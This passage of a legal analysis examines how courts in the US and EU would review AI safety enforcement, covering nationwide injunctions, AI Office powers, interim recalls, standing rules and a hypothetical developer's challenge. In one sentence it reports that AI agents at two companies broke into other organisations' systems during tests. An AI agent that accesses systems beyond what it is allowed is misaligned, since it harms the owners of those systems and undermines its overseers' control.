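Without nationwide relief, people who can't afford to sue must keep obeying a rule that a court has already found unlawful. Justice Jackson warned in her *CASA* dissent that this would fall hardest on "the poor, the uneducated, and the unpopular". Most frontier developers can afford to sue, but an AI rule could also bind start-ups and universities that may not be able to. If each ruling protects only the plaintiffs who sued, the government can also keep a plainly illegal policy in force for everyone else by never appealing its losses.

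Opponents of nationwide orders reply that challengers need only one win to block a rule everywhere, even if the government wins every other case. If five developers sue in five courts, and each judge independently has a 20 percent chance of striking down a sound rule, the chance that at least one does is 67 percent. Challengers can also choose courts they expect to be sympathetic. A nationwide order then pushes the dispute into emergency appeals on a thin record, before other judges have considered it.

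Both arguments are strong for ordinary policies. For an AI safety rule, Congress could avoid much of the conflict by requiring every challenge to go to one court within a short deadline and giving that court power to cancel, suspend or send back the rule for everyone. Federal law already does something similar. When companies challenge the same agency order in several appeals courts within ten days, a judicial panel chooses one of those courts at random. The random choice prevents companies from seeking out a friendly judge, and a single ruling prevents the rule from applying to some developers and not others. But a mistake by that court would affect every developer, and probably only the Supreme Court could correct it.

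## Court review of EU AI Act enforcement

In the European Union, developers' challenges to decisions about their general-purpose AI models already all go to one court, the General Court in Luxembourg. The court has not yet ruled on such a challenge. The European Commission did not gain its enforcement powers over these models until 2 August 2026, and so far it has publicly confirmed only that it has asked developers for information.

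### Brussels or a national authority

The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. National authorities supervise most AI systems, the products that companies build with models. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment, transferred supervision of some of those systems to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 75* now gives the Office exclusive power over systems whose maker, or another company in its group, also developed the underlying model. The Office also supervises AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

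The exceptions could split a single dispute between EU and national courts. Suppose Larkfield sells its model, Heron, in Europe as a chatbot and as a tool for running power grids. The AI Office would supervise the model and the chatbot, but national authorities would supervise the grid tool because it is used in critical infrastructure. Larkfield might have to challenge one order in the EU courts in Luxembourg and another in a German administrative court.

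The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the text on EUR-Lex, they apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. The Omnibus did not postpone enforcement against developers of new models. Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

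### From a question to a recall

The AI Office usually starts by asking a developer for documents. If the answers are inadequate, or it suspects a risk large enough to affect the whole EU, it can test the model itself or appoint outside experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and lets the Commission demand as much access as the developer's own staff have, including to the model's weights. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the testing. This keeps the test questions secret, but Larkfield would have no evidence of its own if it believed the testers had used the wrong version of Heron.

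*Article 93* of the AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that a developer comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The Commission can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but it can request a recall whenever that is necessary and appropriate.

A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The court should therefore treat the request as a binding decision that the developer can challenge, whatever the Commission calls it.

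Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can in urgent cases keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It must first find an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The regulation sets no expiry date for such an order.

Larkfield could argue that the Commission gave itself this power. The Act authorises the Commission to write procedural rules but does not expressly mention interim orders against models. In September 2025 Meta and TikTok won a similar argument about the fees they pay under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. The General Court held that the Commission had put its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in force for up to a year so the Commission could correct the mistake.

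The Commission would cite *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, found that the Commission had an implied power to issue interim orders in competition cases. The Commission could also argue that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model. These arguments are respectable, but *Camera Care* also required the Commission to respect the company's right to be heard.

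### What the company may read and answer

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. Once it has the findings, it can also see the Commission's file. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the documents without redactions, but the company's own staff get redacted versions of the documents that the findings cite. Larkfield would need to hire an outside expert who could spot a faulty test without help from Heron's engineers.

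These rules cover fines but not recalls. For recalls, a recital reproduced by Springlex gives model developers the rights in Article 18 of a 2019 regulation on product checks. Under that article, officials must state their exact grounds and give the company at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, they may act first, but they must hear the company as soon as possible and then promptly review the order.

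A developer therefore has a detailed procedure for seeing the file before a fine, but not before a recall that could cost it far more. Larkfield could still rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees access to one's own file, subject to confidentiality.

### The first four months of enforcement

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. On 11 September, a spokesman for the Commission said publicly that it could recall models "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

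Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed after AI agents at both companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Bloomberg's sources said that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

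The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The scope of the exemption is a question of law, so EU judges would decide it without deferring to the Commission.

Court review of fines may not come soon. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each information request restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

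### Suing in Luxembourg

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a company ask the General Court to annul a Commission decision addressed to it. The company has two months from notification, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power to make the decision, broke an essential procedural rule, broke EU law in some other way, or used its power for an improper purpose. The loser can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

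Filing a case does not suspend the decision. To have it suspended, the company must ask the General Court's president for interim relief and show an arguable case, urgency, and a balance of interests in its favour. Urgency means that the company would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment, and many applications fail because they do not show it.

In September 2023, the Commission designated ByteDance, TikTok's owner, a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes special duties on the largest platforms. ByteDance sued on 16 November and asked the court to suspend its new duties, arguing that they would seriously damage its business and hinder innovation (Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling*).

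On 9 February 2024, the president refused ByteDance's request to suspend its gatekeeper status for lack of urgency, without considering whether the company had an arguable case (Chambers' *TikTok's request for suspension of gatekeeper status*). Abstract claims of harm were not enough (LexBlog). The court considers the finances of a company's whole group, and ByteDance had not shown that any financial loss would be serious and irreparable (European Audiovisual Observatory's *CJEU*).

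The General Court agreed to hear ByteDance's main case quickly. It dismissed the challenge on 17 July 2024, eight months after ByteDance sued, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024). Cases under the DSA have taken longer.

| Challenger | Decision | Interim relief | Ruling on the main case | Time from filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
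| ByteDance | DMA gatekeeper designation | Refused after 12 weeks | Lost, July 2024 | 8 months, expedited |
| Zalando | DSA designation as a very large platform | None | Lost, September 2025 | 26 months |
| Amazon | DSA designation as a very large platform | Partly granted after 12 weeks, reversed 6 months later | Lost, November 2025 | 28 months |
| Meta and TikTok | DSA supervisory fees | None | Won, September 2025 | About 19 months |

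Amazon, by contrast, at first won a suspension of its duty to publish a database of its advertisements, because information can't be made secret again once it is published. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed the suspension in March 2024. Although Amazon might suffer irreparable harm, the vice-president gave more weight to the public interest in applying the new law without a delay of perhaps several years.

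A recall would hurt Larkfield more than these designations hurt ByteDance or Amazon, because it would stop sales. Suppose Heron earns Larkfield €2 million a day in the EU. If the court took as long as it did in ByteDance's case, Larkfield would lose €170 million in the 85 days before the interim ruling and a total of €488 million by the final one. The court might still not consider that harm irreparable, because EU judges generally treat lost money as recoverable later unless the loss threatens the company's survival or would permanently weaken its market position. Larkfield's American sales would weaken its case, so a European start-up with no other product would have a better chance.

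Compensation is less certain than this test assumes. A company that wins an annulment can recover damages only if the Commission's breach was sufficiently serious. Schneider Electric, a French company, had a merger ban annulled in 2002, but the Court of Justice rejected most of its damages claim in 2009. If a recall were careful but mistaken, Larkfield would probably bear the loss itself.

While considering the application, the president can temporarily suspend a decision within days, even before hearing from the Commission. Larkfield would have the best chance of getting such a suspension if it could offer a safe partial restriction in the meantime.

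### How closely judges examine technical evidence

EU judges review the Commission's complex technical assessments for manifest error, meaning an error serious enough to make its conclusion implausible. They don't substitute their own assessment. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice still required judges to check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, that it includes everything relevant, and that it can support the conclusion.

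*Technische Universität München* (1991) is one of the most useful precedents for an AI developer. The Commission had refused to let a Munich university import an electron microscope from Japan duty-free because it thought a European model was equivalent. The Court of Justice held the decision invalid because the Commission had relied on a group of experts who lacked the necessary knowledge of the university's research, had not let the university respond, and had given inadequate reasons. If the AI Office used testers with no experience of power grids to judge Heron's effect on them, its decision would be open to the same objection about expertise.

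In 2022 the General Court annulled the Commission's classification of some titanium dioxide powders as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled. The EU's scientific committee had relied on a rat study without properly considering how the particles clump together and fill more of the lungs. The Court of Justice upheld the result in August 2025, but found that the General Court had in places wrongly replaced the scientists' judgement with its own.

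Judges are more lenient when officials acknowledge that the science is uncertain. Pfizer challenged an EU ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to healthy animals to make them grow. The EU's scientific committee had not thought the evidence justified a ban. The General Court upheld the ban in 2002, because legislators may take precautions against a risk that is plausible but unproven. But they cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk, and they must give scientific reasons for rejecting their advisers' opinion.

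On this reasoning, an inconclusive result like that of the Commerce Department's substation trial would probably support some precaution. Larkfield would do better to challenge the trial's inputs, such as the version of Heron the testers used. It could also argue that a recall was disproportionate because a restriction on questions about grids would have worked as well. EU law requires officials to choose the least burdensome suitable measure, so the Commission would need to show why the restriction was inadequate.

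Thorough judicial review can take more than a decade. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for giving computer makers anticompetitive rebates. The General Court annulled the fine in 2022 after finding errors in the Commission's economic analysis, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2024.

As with British penalty appeals, a company can get a fuller reconsideration of a fine than of an order that closes its business. Article 101, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives the EU courts "unlimited jurisdiction" to cancel, reduce or increase a fine. In 2022, for example, the General Court cut Google's €4.34 billion fine over its Android phone software to €4.125 billion. This power does not extend to a recall, which the court can annul but not rewrite.

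### The clementine importer's rule

If someone other than the developer challenges an enforcement decision, the court will usually dismiss the case before considering any evidence. To challenge a decision addressed to someone else, a person must show that it concerns them directly and individually. In *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), a German importer challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany lower its duty on clementines. The Court of Justice held that the decision did not concern him individually, because anyone could import clementines. To sue, he needed a characteristic or circumstance that set him apart as clearly as if the Commission had addressed the decision to him.

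A hospital that used Heron would have the same problem, because any hospital could have used it. So would a citizen who feared that the Commission had been too lenient. In *Carvalho* (2021), families from several countries argued that EU climate targets were too weak to protect their homes and livelihoods. The Court of Justice rejected the case because climate change affects everyone in one way or another. By that logic, the more people an AI disaster would harm, the harder it is for any one of them to sue. American courts, by contrast, can recognise a widely shared injury as grounds for standing if it is concrete.

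The rule keeps a small court from hearing every complaint about EU policy, and the Court of Justice has defended it by pointing to the other routes the treaties provide. For AI, those routes are limited. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national authority that a company has broken the Act. The AI Office can also act on such complaints about the systems it supervises, but the amended Act sets no deadline for answering them. The Office must answer within four months when a national authority refers a well-founded suspicion about one of those systems, so a campaign group might do better to persuade its national authority to make a referral.

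Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a company or public body uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. A rejected job applicant, for example, could ask the employer what part the software played. The right applies against the company or public body, not the regulator, and may have little effect until the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027.

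Businesses that build on someone else's model have a stronger position. They can complain to the Commission about the model's developer, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. If the Commission opened proceedings because of such a complaint, it must hear the business before closing them. In competition law, the Court of Justice has let some complainants challenge a decision to close a case because they had procedural rights in it. Businesses that complain under the AI Act could make the same argument, though no court has yet ruled on it.

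A person can also challenge a national authority's decision in a national court. If the decision depends on an EU measure, the judge can ask the Court of Justice whether that measure is valid. Only the EU courts can strike it down. The microscope case reached the Court of Justice this way, from a German tax court. These references take about 17 months on average. The person also needs a national decision to contest, which may not exist if the Commission deals directly with Larkfield. A developer cannot use this route to escape the two-month limit. In *TWD* (1994), the Court of Justice held that a company that clearly could have sued in Luxembourg but did not may not challenge the decision later in a national court.

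### One recall in Luxembourg and Washington

Suppose the European Commission and the US Commerce Department order Heron off the market on the same day because of the same test. For the table, suppose also that Congress has clearly authorised the American order and left review to the Administrative Procedure Act (APA).

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing beforehand | At least 10 working days to respond, unless the matter is urgent | Usually notice and a chance to respond, unless the matter is urgent; courts disagree about how much proof of urgency to demand |
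| Time to an interim ruling | About 12 weeks for ByteDance and Amazon, though a temporary suspension can come within days | 17 and 30 days after Anthropic sued |
| Lost revenue as irreparable harm | Rarely, unless the company's survival or market position is at stake | Often, if the company cannot recover it from the government |
| Review of the evidence | Manifest error, with a close check of facts and proportionality | Arbitrary-and-capricious review, normally on the administrative record |
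| Who can sue besides Larkfield | Very few others | Customers with a concrete loss, if a statute gives them a right to sue |

Larkfield would probably get an answer sooner in Washington. The July FRONTIER Act's ban on early review could remove that advantage for up to 45 days. The EU has no such ban, so Larkfield could ask the General Court's president on the first day to suspend even an interim order.

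An early American ruling could also help Larkfield in Europe. The General Court would not have to follow it, but if the ruling showed that the testers had used an outdated version of Heron, Larkfield could send the test logs to the Commission and ask it to lift the recall. That might work faster than the lawsuit, because EU judges generally assess a decision on the facts as they stood when the Commission made it.
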